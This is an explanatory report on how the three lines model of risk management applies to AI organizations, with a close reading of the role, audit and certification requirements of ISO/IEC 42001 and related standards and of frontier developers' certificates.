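# Management, oversight and assurance roles in AI standards and auditing guidance, and whether they fit frontier AI developers

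## What is the three lines model, and which AI documents assign such roles?

The three lines model divides the work of managing risk within an organization. The first line is the managers and staff who build or run something and are responsible for its risks. The second line is the risk, compliance and other specialists who support the first line, monitor it and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which independently checks whether the other two do their jobs and reports to the governing body, usually a board of directors. The model took hold in banking, and the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, gave it its best-known form.

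Organizations that build or use artificial intelligence also have to decide who manages its risks, who oversees that work and who checks it. Several widely used documents cover at least part of this, some for any organization that works with AI and others only for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Not all of these documents use the vocabulary of three lines, but the model is useful for assessing them because it separates challenge from inside management from assurance from outside it, which are easy to confuse. Assurance here means an independent, evidence-based conclusion on whether controls work.

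### How the lines work in a bank

When a bank has a desk that lends to shipping firms, the desk's loan officers are the first line. They meet borrowers, set terms, approve loans and answer for the losses if the loans go bad. The risk department is the second line. It decides how the bank measures credit risk, watches the whole loan book and objects when the desk lends too much to one industry. The internal auditors are the third line, and they neither make loans nor set limits. They check a sample of loan files to see whether the officers kept to the limits and whether the risk department noticed when they did not, then report the results to the board's audit committee.

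This matches the definition in *Corporate governance* (2026), the current guidelines from the Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors. The committee also puts the compliance department in the second line and bars internal auditors from developing or operating anything that belongs to the first two lines.

The board sits above the three lines. The IIA acknowledged in a footnote to its 2020 position paper that the governing body logically forms a "line" too, but left it unnumbered to avoid confusion. The board decides how much risk the bank will accept and gives management authority and money. It oversees internal audit by hiring and firing the chief audit executive, approving the audit plan, and meeting the auditors without management in the room.

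The second line is only partly independent of management. The bank's risk department is separate from the lending desk and can object to a deal, and its head may report straight to the board. But it also helped to write the lending limits, so if the board asked it whether those limits were any good, it would be assessing its own work. The IIA's *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* (2013) describes second-line functions as "by nature management functions" that can step in and change the controls, and therefore cannot give the board a truly independent analysis of them. The 2020 paper states that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever the reporting lines.

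Bank supervisors use "independent" differently. The Basel Committee counts risk management, compliance and internal audit as "control functions" with a responsibility "independent from management". The difference is smaller than it appears, because the committee's description of the three lines requires only that the second line be independent of the first, while audit must be independent of both. Even so, a requirement for "independent review" is unclear unless it specifies whom the reviewer must be independent of.

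The lines are also roles rather than organizational units. Under the 2020 paper, a team or even one person may hold both first-line and second-line duties. The rule is stricter for the third line, whose auditors do not make management decisions or give assurance on anything they run now or ran recently. If the board wants assurance on such an area, a qualified third party has to provide it.

### From banking practice to the IIA's papers

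Nobody has established where the model came from. Schuett (2023), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, mentions theories of military, sporting and quality-control origins, and finds what were probably the first explicit references in 2003, one of them in a report by the UK's Financial Services Authority. The financial crisis of 2007–2008 made the model popular, as regulators began to pay more attention to chief risk officers and boards' risk committees and also recommended the three lines. In 2010 two European associations, one of risk managers and one of internal auditors, published guidance with a diagram of the model. According to *The Three Lines in 2026*, a commentary by the risk software vendor Protecht, the IIA adapted that version in January 2013 and spread it internationally.

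The 2013 paper sorts functions into those that own and manage risk, those that oversee it, and those that provide independent assurance. The IIA held that all three should exist in some form in every organization, "regardless of size or complexity", and that risk management is normally strongest when they are separate. It allowed organizations, mainly small ones, to combine them in exceptional situations if someone explained the effect to the board.

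Five months later, the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards harshly criticised the model in *Changing banking for good* (2013). In a passage that the consultancy Rhizome (2019) reproduces, the commission found that the three lines had apparently "promoted a wholly misplaced sense of security" in banks. It found that responsibilities had blurred and that staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the status to challenge colleagues who brought in revenue. According to *Risk management and internal audit*, a position paper from the Chartered IIA, the British auditors' institute, the commission proposed properly separating the lines and giving particular non-executive directors personal responsibility.

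The IIA's next revision instead made the model more flexible. The IIA (2020) put the first two lines together under management and stated that organizations may blend or separate them, whereas the 2013 version had treated combining lines as an exception. It also dropped "defense" from the name, on the ground that decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defense.

By then the model was close to standard. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, of whom 75% said their organization followed it. That figure slightly overstates adoption because the survey left out respondents who had never heard of the model. In a 2021 survey of 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% had implemented it, as had 96% of those at financial institutions.

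### The 2026 Statement and the dispute over blurred lines

On 8 July 2026 the IIA replaced the 2020 paper, which it had re-edited in 2024, with a Statement of Position titled *Assurance and Advice in Support of Effective Governance: Three Lines Model*. A companion Statement covers internal audit's role in enterprise risk management, the coordinated handling of risk across an organization.

Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, and Protecht both observe that the core of the model is unchanged, with management owning risk, specialists providing support and challenge, and internal audit giving independent assurance. The updated Statement changes the emphasis and explains more. The IIA's *Statements of Position* page names the board as the primary audience. The text distinguishes assurance from advice more carefully and says more about how the lines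 should coordinate and when one may rely on another's work. It also has a new diagram, as IIA Nederland's *The IIA publishes updated Statements of Position* (2026) notes. The Statement also introduces "integrated assurance", in which audit, risk and compliance pool their planning and reporting. The passage reprinted in the IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) describes this as a more mature form of coordination but "not a structural requirement".

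Critics have two complaints about blurring, one at each border of the second line.

Norman Marks, a writer on governance and risk, objects in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines* that the new definition does not clearly separate the second line from the first. Under that definition, second-line roles provide "specialized expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge", which he thinks could describe almost any function. An information security team, for example, designs and runs controls, which is first-line work, but also advises and challenges everyone else. A finance department does the same. The 2013 paper named six typical second-line functions, including security, quality and compliance, while the new one names none. The vagueness Marks dislikes dates back to at least 2020, because that year's paper already had "expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge".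 He wrongly presents the supportive wording as a break with a 2020 definition in which the second line would "oversee" the first and "set policies", but the 2020 paper contains no such definition. He ends by asking, fairly, which decision by a board or an executive the model would change.

The boundary between the second and third lines matters more for assurance because it affects whether the check is independent. Protecht's head of research says the two Statements together move internal audit into work that a risk department would normally do, such as facilitating workshops to identify risks or advising on how to respond to them. The main Statement describes internal audit as the integrator of assurance across the organization, a role he would give to the second line. He acknowledges that a less charitable reader might see this as internal auditors expanding their territory.

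The Society for Corporate Governance, whose members are corporate secretaries, general counsel and other governance professionals, had raised a similar worry before the final text was published. Its *Comment Letter on IIA Stakeholder Review Draft* (2026), dated 20 March, responds to a draft in which internal audit could take on or oversee some second-line duties, such as monitoring. The Society warned of unclear roles and of self-review, where auditors assess their own work, and it asked the IIA not to present such overlaps as a default. It also wanted assurances that the model would not enlarge boards' duties, and it thought the draft overstated how autonomously internal audit operates in practice. Morrison (2026), in *Society Submits Comment Letter on Draft Update to the Three Lines Model*, describes the input as coming from only "a small group of members" of the Society.

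In response to these concerns, the IIA's Statement requires safeguards for the audit function's independence and its auditors' objectivity when a chief audit executive takes on second-line responsibilities. According to Protecht, these include clearly defined roles, a separation between advisory and assurance work, openness about conflicts of interest, and a ban on making decisions for management. The Internal Audit Foundation's *New Research Highlights Increased Synergy between Internal Audit and Risk Management* (2026) found that about 32% of audit leaders report at least some second-line involvement, but 80% of respondents report no shared duties that put audit's independence at risk. The foundation concludes that the threat to independence remains "theoretical".

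The survey gives only limited support for that conclusion, because the respondents were audit and risk professionals judging their own arrangements, which is roughly the problem that the safeguards are meant to solve. The overlap between audit and risk management is also growing. In North America, the share of chief audit executives who run enterprise risk management as well as audit rose from 27% to 34% between 2021 and 2025. Second-line teams can also come to look like audit. *The Three Lines Intertwined*, published in the IIA's magazine *Internal Auditor*, describes second-line testing teams that "often resemble audit functions". The safeguard in the 2020 paper does the most to remove self-review, because an outsider gives the assurance wherever audit has managed the activity. The other safeguards mostly disclose or limit self-review. *Integrated vs coordinated assurance*, from the British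 accountancy body ICAEW, says regulators still want to see clear separation between the lines.

### Four kinds of document

Documents that assign roles for AI differ in what happens to an organization that ignores them.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a certifiable standard, which means an outside body can check its requirements and an organization that meets them can get a certificate. It specifies an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes an organization uses to direct its AI work.

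A voluntary framework offers practices to choose from. Examples include the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and its companion Playbook of suggested actions. Companies' own public commitments and researchers' proposals are, in effect, voluntary frameworks too.

Guidance for auditors affects the organizations they audit only through the questions they ask. Examples include the IIA's AI Auditing Framework and guidance from supreme audit institutions such as the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which are the highest public auditors in their countries.

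Laws and codes create or specify duties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are statutes about frontier developers. Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, but the duties in the EU's AI Act bind them either way, and the code is a recognized way to show that they meet those duties.

| Document | Kind | Issuer and date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
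| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certifiable standard | International standards bodies ISO and IEC, December 2023 | Voluntary, unless a contract or a law requires it |
| AI Risk Management Framework and Playbook | Voluntary framework | NIST, January 2023 | None of its own |
| AI Auditing Framework | Guidance for auditors | IIA, 2017–2018, revised 2024 | None for the audited organization |
| AI Accountability Framework | Guidance for auditors | GAO, June 2021 | None of its own; GAO's audit powers come from statute |
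| *Auditing machine learning algorithms* | Guidance for auditors | Audit institutions of five European countries, 2020 | None of its own |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Code | Independent experts, for the European Commission, July 2025 | Voluntary to sign; tied to binding duties in the AI Act |
| SB 53 | Law | California, signed September 2025 | Binding on the developers it covers |
| RAISE Act | Law | New York, signed December 2025 | Binding on the developers it covers |

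The three lines model would fall among the voluntary frameworks, but its history suggests that such frameworks can come to be treated as requirements. IIA leaders told Marks in 2013 that they did not intend it as a governance framework for organizations to adopt. Yet the first recommended practice in that year's paper is to structure risk and control processes in accordance with the model. The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks* later strengthened its guidance on the three lines. According to the 2020 paper, statute now requires some regulated financial institutions to have reporting lines that secure the second line's independence. The Society for Corporate Governance had this kind of change in mind when it asked the IIA to repeat that the model is not a benchmark or an auditing checklist. A voluntary AI document could also come to be treated as a requirement.

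### The model applied to AI companies

In 2023, Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, found very little guidance on using the three lines model in an AI company. The first version of the IIA's AI framework, a three-part series from 2017–2018, refers to the model but gives it no key role. NIST's Playbook suggests the model "or a similar mechanism", in Schuett's paraphrase, but does not specify how to implement it. Schuett also found a short section on the model in a blog post from the consultancy PwC. The companies did not seem to have adopted the model either. He found no public sign of it at medium-sized AI labs and no mention of it in the big technology firms' filings to the US securities regulator, though all of those firms appeared to have an internal audit function.

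So he drew up a version himself. The first line is research and product development. The second is a risk management team and a legal and compliance team. The third is an internal audit team under a chief audit executive, with a board audit committee above it. His sample organization chart puts a "head of alignment", who leads work on making AI systems behave as their makers intend, in charge of research teams, which belong to the first line in his scheme. On that reading, having "safety" in its name does not make a team that builds or trains models part of the second line.

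Schuett expected the model to have three benefits: it could reveal gaps in risk coverage, make risk management practices more effective, and help the board oversee executives. He acknowledged that he found no high-quality study of whether the model as a whole reduces risk. The evidence on risk reduction concerns only internal audit. For example, in a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units. A study of the 500 largest Danish companies did link first- and second-line practices to better results, but only financial ones. Schuett considered past scandals weak evidence against the model, because poor implementation may explain them, and its lasting popularity weak evidence for it, because companies may keep using it out of habit. The model also has so many versions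 that researchers struggle to compare them.

The criticisms Schuett collected from banking are more informative, because they describe how the lines fail. In 2015, Arndorfer and Minto listed four weaknesses. First-line staff are rewarded more for profit than for caution. Second-line staff are too close to the profit-seekers and adopt their attitudes. Second-line staff also often lack the skill to challenge what the first line does. Finally, the quality of internal audit depends on the individuals doing it. Another critic added that the second line may not realize that it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. Schuett took these criticisms seriously but did not reject the model. He thought an AI company should focus more on how to implement the model well than on whether it works in general. That is reasonable advice for a company, but it is of little help to a regulator who wants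 to know what adopting the model would achieve.

He also doubted that better evidence from other industries would apply to AI companies, because they have a special focus on research and because a general-purpose technology brings a broader range of risks than most products do. Both points are relevant to the distinction between developers and deployers, though his article treats development and deployment together. A deployer is an organization that uses an AI system in its own work, often one bought from a supplier. The bank becomes a deployer if its lending desk buys a credit-scoring model. The desk still owns the loans, the risk department can compare the scores with actual defaults, and the auditors can check both. All three have long experience with bad loans. A frontier developer has less experience of this kind to draw on. Some of its risks arise in research, before there is a product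 or a client. The harm may fall on people who never dealt with the company, and the staff best able to judge a new model are often the ones who built it. A document may therefore give the bank all the roles it needs and still leave the developer with a second line that cannot assess what the first line shows it. For each document in the table, it matters whether it was written with deployers or frontier developers in mind.

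## What roles does ISO/IEC 42001 require, and how independent must they be?

ISO/IEC 42001 makes executives responsible for an organization's AI management system and requires internal audits of it. It gives the board no duties and does not create a separate second line. Internal audit is the only role for which it requires any independence, and audit results must be reported to managers but not necessarily to the board. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024) adopts the original edition, ISO/IEC (2023), without changes.

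### What is mandatory

Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements, which use the word "shall". Any organization that seeks certification has to follow them, as IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* explains.

Annex A lists 38 controls, which are measures that maintain or modify a risk. An organization must compare its own controls with this list, but it may leave out any listed control it does not need if it gives a reason. Annex B offers guidance on carrying out each control, mostly as things organizations "should" do. ISO and IEC label both annexes "normative", which usually marks binding text, but an organization only has to consider the guidance in Annex B. It may modify that guidance or write its own without justifying the choice.

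| Provision | Who acts | Line it resembles | Mandatory? | Independence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 and 5.2: leadership and AI policy | Top management | Management, at the head of the first and second lines | Yes | None |
| 5.3: conformity and performance reporting | Whoever top management chooses | Second line | Yes | None |
| 6.1.3: approval of the treatment plan and residual risk | "Designated management" | First line | Yes | None |
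| 9.2: internal audit | Auditors the organization selects | Third line, without its link to the board | Yes | Objective and impartial audits |
| 9.3: management review | Top management | Management's check on itself | Yes | None |
| A.3.2: AI roles and responsibilities | The organization | Depends on the role | Unless the organization justifies leaving it out | None |
| A.3.3: reporting of concerns | The organization | None; a channel alongside the lines | Unless the organization justifies leaving it out | None in the control itself; the guidance recommends protection for those who report |

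### Top management and the governing body

Clause 5.1 gives top management eight duties, including ensuring that an AI policy and AI objectives exist and fit the organization's strategy, building the standard's requirements into ordinary business processes, providing resources, and ensuring that the management system achieves its intended results. Clause 5.2 requires top management to establish the AI policy, with commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the management system. In a bank, the chief executive would do this work. In the three lines model, top management heads both the first and the second line. Top management doesn't need to be independent, since its job is to run the management system.

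The standard defines top management as the people who direct and control an organization "at the highest level". It defines a governing body as those "accountable for the performance and conformance of the organization", such as a board of directors, a board committee or trustees. The term "governing body" does not appear in clauses 4 to 10, but Annex B recommends that the governing body's policies inform the AI policy.

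The definitions suggest that "top management" does not include the board, even though a board also directs a company at the highest level. According to a note, some organizations, particularly small ones, will not have a governing body "separate from top management", which implies that the two are different wherever a company has both. The omission probably comes from the common structure that ISO and IEC use for management system standards, rather than from a judgment about AI. Standards on subjects such as quality, safety and security share the same clause titles and much of the same text, and the clauses on leadership, audit and management review follow this structure.

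The omission does affect who decides how much risk is acceptable. In a bank the board makes that decision. Clause 6.1.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 leaves it to "the organization" to establish criteria that distinguish acceptable from unacceptable AI risks, so executives can set them without consulting the board.

If the management system covers only part of an organization, top management means the people who run that part. A company could therefore apply the standard to one product, and the head of that product could sign the policy, receive the performance reports and review the system without involving the chief executive.

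### Conformity, reporting and the acceptance of risk

Clause 5.3 requires top management to assign responsibility for ensuring that the management system conforms to the standard and for reporting to top management on the system's performance. Top management must also ensure that people know who holds the other "relevant roles", but the clause does not list them.

Both responsibilities resemble the second-line work of a bank's compliance and risk departments. Those departments are separate from the lending desk, but clause 5.3 requires no such separation, so one person can hold both responsibilities and also lead development of the AI system. The clause gives that person authority over conformity, which might extend to insisting on a missing risk assessment, but it gives no one the power to object to a launch when the required paperwork is complete. A particular model can still be too dangerous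 to release even if the management system conforms to the standard.

Clause 6.1.3 covers decisions about particular risks. After assessing its AI risks, an organization draws up a risk treatment plan. It must then obtain approval "from the designated management" for the plan and for accepting the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains once the controls are in place. This is a first-line role, because whoever accepts a risk owns it.

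The standard does not define "designated management", require these managers to be senior, or exclude people with a stake in the decision. A product manager can accept the residual risks of her own product even if her bonus depends on its release. The approval still has some value, because others can later hold the managers who gave it responsible for the decision.

### Internal audit and management review

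Clause 9.2 comes closest to creating a third line. It requires internal audits at planned intervals to check whether the management system meets the standard and the organization's own requirements, and whether it works effectively. The organization must select auditors and conduct audits to ensure "objectivity and the impartiality of the audit process". The standard also defines an audit as an "independent" process.

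The standard does not specify whom auditors must be independent of. The most natural reading is that they may not audit their own work, since people can hardly be impartial about how well they did their own jobs. A requirement that auditors be independent of management as a whole is harder to find in the text. An engineer from another team could qualify, as could a compliance officer who had no part in the AI management system, though neither would belong to the third line in the IIA's model. The organization may also hire an outside party to conduct the audit on its behalf.

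Audit results must go to "relevant managers". These could include the manager whose work was audited, which is sensible, since that manager will have to correct any problems. The results must also feed into the management review, so top management learns at least of the trends in them. But no clause requires anyone to send them to the board. If auditors find that the chief executive ignored the company's AI policy, they can meet the standard by reporting this to the chief executive. Auditors under ISO/IEC 42001 therefore lack the protection that a bank's auditors get from their direct link to the board.

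Auditors also check the management system only against the standard and the organization's own requirements. If a company has a rule against releasing a model above a certain level of danger, they can check whether staff followed it. If it has no such rule, or a lax one, the company can still pass the audit. Auditors do look at effectiveness, but the standard defines this as how far an organization carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results, so a company that plans to do little can still count as effective.

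Clause 9.3 requires top management to review the whole management system at planned intervals. Top management must consider, among other inputs, audit and monitoring results, failures to meet requirements and what the organization did about them, and then decide on improvements and any changes the system needs. The review resembles a board's oversight, except that the reviewers also established the policy and provided the resources.

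The list of required inputs does not mention residual risks managers have accepted or concerns staff have reported. Monitoring results may include these, but a review that never discussed them could still meet the clause. So a product manager can accept a serious risk under clause 6.1.3, and the standard does not require anyone to report that decision to the chief executive.

### How an organization can leave out a control

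An organization can avoid the controls in Annex A more easily than the clauses. It does this through a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies including or excluding controls.

Under Clause 6.1.3, the organization chooses how to treat the risks it has found and identifies the controls it needs to do so. It compares those controls with Annex A to check that it has not missed a necessary one, and adds its own where Annex A is not enough. It then writes the statement of applicability, giving a reason for each control it excludes. The clause's examples of acceptable reasons are that the risk assessment shows no need for the control or that external requirements, such as laws, do not demand it. For example, a company that only uses a bought chatbot could exclude the control on preparing data for AI systems.

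The organization thus justifies its exclusions with its own risk assessment. Internal auditors or an outside certifier may question a weak justification, but the standard does not specify how strong it must be.

Control A.3.2, one of two Annex A controls on internal organization, requires an organization to define and allocate AI roles "according to the needs of the organization". The guidance in B.3.2 lists twelve areas that can need a defined role, including development, data quality, safety, risk management and human oversight. These areas include both first-line and second-line work, but the guidance does not recommend assigning them to different people. Even if a company excludes A.3.2, clause 5.3 still requires top management to assign the relevant roles.

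Control A.3.3 has no such backstop in the clauses. It requires a process for reporting concerns about the organization's role with respect to an AI system throughout the system's life. The process does not belong to any of the three lines, since the concerns may be about any of them. According to the guidance in B.3.3, it should be open to employees and contractors and offer confidentiality, anonymity or both. Qualified people with the power to investigate and resolve concerns should run it. The organization should protect both those who report concerns and those who investigate them from reprisals, and respond within an appropriate time.

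This control does more to let people contradict their managers than any other part of the standard except the audit clause. But reports escalate to management, so it is unclear who should receive a concern about the chief executive. A company can also exclude the control if it can justify doing so. Excluding it would matter most at a frontier developer, where few people outside the team that built a model may be able to judge it.

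### Does any clause create a second line?

ISO/IEC 42001 also does not require a separate second line for risk assessment, impact assessment, monitoring or testing. It makes "the organization" responsible for assessing AI risks (clause 6.1.2), assessing a system's effects on individuals and societies (clause 6.1.4), and monitoring and evaluation (clause 9.1). The Annex A controls on testing a system and ensuring that it meets requirements before deployment do the same. Clause 9.1 requires the organization to decide what to monitor, how and when, but not who should do it. The guidance on impact assessments recommends that an organization's procedures specify who performs them, but lets the organization choose. The team that builds a system can therefore assess its risks, test it and clear it for release.

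A good second line provides effective challenge, meaning critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to change a decision. Of these three, ISO/IEC 42001 requires only expertise. Clause 7.2 requires organizations to ensure that people whose work affects AI performance are competent. No clause requires a reviewer outside the development team or gives a reviewer power to delay a release.

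ISO and IEC deliberately left such matters open. According to its introduction, the standard "avoids specific guidance on management processes", and organizations can combine it with other frameworks. A company can therefore build all three lines into its AI management system. Some users of ISO/IEC standards have defined the roles themselves. For example, the New South Wales Government's *AI Assessment Framework Guidance* (2024) gives the Australian state's agencies standard role descriptions based on ISO/IEC standards. It encourages public servants to consider writing the responsibilities into performance plans.

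This flexibility is reasonable in a standard for organizations of every size, because a firm with ten employees cannot staff three lines. But it also means conformity is not evidence that anyone in a company can challenge the people who build its AI systems.

### What ISO/IEC 38507 and ISO/IEC 23894 add

Two companion standards add to ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 38507, on the governance of AI, covers much of what ISO/IEC 42001 leaves out about boards. It is addressed to members of the governing body (ISO/IEC, 2022), though the OECD's catalogue of AI policies notes that it also guides executive managers, outside specialists and public authorities (OECD, 2026). It covers developers too, because it defines "use of AI" to include developing a system.

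Under ISO/IEC 38507, the governing body cannot delegate its accountability for everything the organization does. Management chooses particular AI systems under its guidance. Members of the governing body should inform themselves about AI and assess its intended use as part of the organization's risk appetite, meaning the amount and type of risk the organization is willing to take. The standard warns that members can face penalties or removal from office if poor oversight allows problems to arise. A governing body that lacks the capacity for this oversight can improve its members' AI skills, review the organization's use of AI more often, or set up subcommittees on subjects such as risk, audit and ethics.

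The later clauses cover the organization below the board. According to *Governance of AI by organisations*, by the law firm CMS, they recommend a chain of responsibility that makes clear who is accountable, individually and collectively. They also suggest that an organization might create an ethics review board to supervise the impact of its AI systems.

ISO/IEC 38507 suggests a board subcommittee on audit, which would give internal auditors someone other than a manager to report to. But the clause does not require auditors to report to the subcommittee, or provide for anyone to challenge management's risk assessments on the board's behalf. The standard therefore strengthens board oversight more than the second line.

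ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management (ISO/IEC, 2023), describes a governing body, or board, that defines the overall risk appetite and delegates identifying, assessing and treating risks to management. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves this division of responsibilities to "the organization". Under ISO/IEC 23894, top management should also know what specialized resources managing AI risk can require, and allocate them.

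Much of the rest refers readers to ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, with additions for AI. One addition is a warning that historical information about AI can be limited and expectations can change quickly. Both conditions make a second line's work harder.

An organization that adopts ISO/IEC 42001 does not have to follow its companion standards, ISO/IEC 38507 and ISO/IEC 23894, which appear in notes and guidance. The only normative reference in ISO/IEC 42001 (a document whose content counts as part of its requirements) is a standard on AI concepts and terminology. A company can therefore conform to ISO/IEC 42001 even if its directors have not read ISO/IEC 38507, which was written for them.

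### The leanest assignment in a 50-person company

A hypothetical company of 50 people sells software for ranking job applicants, built on a supplier's language model. It has a chief executive, a head of product who runs the engineering team, a finance manager, and a board that includes outside investors. On a literal reading of ISO/IEC 42001, three people could fill every role the standard requires.

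The chief executive is top management. He approves the AI policy and objectives, provides a budget, and holds an annual management review where he records his decisions.

The head of product takes on both responsibilities under clause 5.3, ensuring conformity and reporting to the chief executive on how the system performs. Her engineers assess the risks and draft the treatment plan. As the designated management, she also approves the plan and accepts the residual risk.

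The finance manager is the internal auditor. He needs some training, but the company can plausibly call him objective because he has no part in building the software or running the management system. The company could instead hire a consultant for a few days. Either way, the audit report goes to the head of product and the chief executive.

A one-page list of who does what would probably satisfy control A.3.2. Control A.10.2 requires the company to settle which responsibilities belong to its supplier and its customers. Annex B allows the company to use an existing reporting channel for concerns. It could try to exclude A.3.3, the control on reporting concerns, by arguing that everyone in a small office can talk to the chief executive. That would be a weak justification for software that affects people's careers, and an auditor might well reject it. The board has no role in any of these arrangements.

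Suppose the engineers find that the software ranks older applicants below younger ones with similar records. They propose warning customers and testing again in six months. The head of product, who has already promised the release to a large client, approves the plan and accepts the residual risk.

At the next audit, the finance manager checks that the engineers assessed the risk and the likely effects on applicants, that the head of product approved the plan, and that customers received the warning. Unless the company's own criteria ruled out this much bias, he finds nothing wrong, and the chief executive sees a clean audit at his annual review. The head of product, the finance manager and the chief executive have all done what the standard requires, but nobody independent of the release has judged whether the risk was acceptable.

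Under the IIA's 2020 paper, the head of product could combine her first-line and second-line duties, but the finance manager would not count as a third line, because he is part of management and does not report to the board.

Two easy changes would help. The chief executive could decide on serious residual risks himself, and the finance manager could also send his report to the board. The chief executive is still part of management, but he would be less committed to a particular release. ISO/IEC 42001 permits both changes but does not require them, even for a company with 5,000 employees. Its role clauses are no stricter for larger organizations or more dangerous systems, although the guidance in Annex B recommends considering the risks when assigning roles.

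## What does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate show about a developer?

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is an outside body's statement that an AI management system conforms to the standard within a stated scope. It is reasonable evidence that the people inside that scope have assigned roles and carry out internal audits and management reviews, but weak evidence that a model is safe. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all hold certificates, but the public descriptions mostly concern commercial products. Only OpenAI's mentions models as well as products, and none mentions training runs or internal use of unreleased models.

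### From the choice of scope to renewal

Private certification bodies, not ISO, inspect companies, as the think tank CEPA explains. National accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States, UKAS in Britain and NABCB in India, assess the certifiers. Certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to management systems of every kind, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules for AI. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist for certifiers that want accreditation, reproduces clauses from both.

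A firm can also run a certification scheme without accreditation. Linford & Company, an audit firm, describes its process in *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services* but warns that it is not accredited for this standard, so any certificate it issues under the scheme is unaccredited. A customer who sees a certificate should therefore check who, if anyone, accredited the certifier.

A company first proposes the scope of its certificate, which may be one product or the whole business. The certifier must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. It must also check that the scope matches the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the company uses and those it leaves out, and that the company's risk assessment covers links to services outside the scope, such as shared computer systems. These rules stop a company from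 excluding a significant process behind a certified product, but they do not require it to certify its other products.

The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors study the design of the management system on paper, including the AI policy and the risk assessment, and judge whether the company is ready for stage 2. The certifier reviews their report before deciding whether to go on. In stage 2, the auditors check whether the company has put the system into practice and follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. They interview staff, observe work and read records. The auditors check only samples, and NABCB's checklist includes the rule that every audit report must say so in a disclaimer.

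Auditors record each failure to meet a requirement as a "nonconformity". Before granting the certificate, the certifier must verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformities. For minor ones, it only needs an acceptable plan to correct them. The people who decide whether to grant the certificate must not be the ones who carried out the audit.

A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier returns for a surveillance audit at least once a calendar year, and in the third year it audits the whole system again before renewing the certificate. Surveillance audits can be narrower, but each must examine the company's internal audits, management review, complaint handling and any changes. The certifier can visit at short notice to investigate a complaint, and it must suspend the certificate if the company seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements.

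Between visits, the company must promptly tell the certifier about anything that may affect its management system's ability to meet the standard. The listed examples include new owners, new key managers and major changes to processes. They don't include new models, although a frontier developer can release several in a year.

### What certifiers must know, and whom they may not advise

ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), published in July, requires each auditor to have a university-level education or equivalent training, four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. Auditors also need 24 hours of training and recent experience of auditing management systems. Until the end of 2027, a lead auditor's experience of information security audits can substitute for experience of AI audits.

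One year is not much preparation for auditing a company that trains the most capable models. The standard partly makes up for this by setting requirements for the audit team as a whole. The team must understand machine learning and the technical side of the activity it audits, and be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. The certifier must define further criteria for the client's technical field, such as natural language processing, and can bring in technical experts to advise the auditors. But ISO's criteria do not mention experience of training large models or testing them for dangerous capabilities, so each certifier decides how much of this experience its team needs.

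The rules on impartiality are stricter. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name, or recommend specific solutions to the problems it finds. It also may not outsource the audits. Under the general rules, staff who have advised a client on its management system should normally wait two years before helping to certify it.

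These rules keep certifiers from auditing their own advice. They do less to address the conflict of interest that arises because the client chooses and pays the certifier. The certifier must show that commercial pressure does not compromise its judgment, and Schellman, the firm that certified Anthropic, has appointed an independent committee to safeguard its impartiality. A certifier that refused many certificates would still risk losing clients to a more lenient one, and accreditation is the main protection against this pressure to be lenient.

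Frontier developers keep much of their work secret, which can limit what auditors see. Before the audit, the client must tell the certifier about any relevant information it cannot show auditors, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier decides it cannot audit the system properly without that information, the audit cannot go ahead until the client arranges access. Outsiders do not learn how the certifier made this judgment.

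A certifier is outside all three lines and more independent of management than any internal auditor, but it reports to much the same people. The auditors present their conclusions to the client's management, and the written report goes to "the client", with no mention of the board. If the auditors find an immediate and significant risk, the lead auditor must tell the client and, if possible, the certifier. The findings are confidential unless a law or contract requires disclosure.

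### Which frontier developers hold certificates

Among the companies that give a date, Google was the first to announce its certificate. *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* (Manfra, 2024), published on 18 December 2024, reports an accredited certificate but does not name the certifier. Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate on 13 January 2025, issued by Schellman, a certifier accredited by ANAB. Both certificates predate ISO/IEC 42006, so the initial audits took place before that standard's rules on auditors' competence were final.

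OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page and Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* don't give the date or certifier of the companies' certificates. CEPA lists Amazon's cloud division, AWS, as another holder, also without a date or certifier.

| Developer | Scope in public descriptions | Training and internal use of models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Consumer and business AI products and models, as "AI producer" and "AI provider" | Development of models appears to be covered; internal use is not mentioned |
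| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app | Neither is mentioned |
| Anthropic | "Our AI management system"; a help page on commercial products lists the certificate | Neither is mentioned |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat | Development of these two products is covered; training of models is not mentioned |
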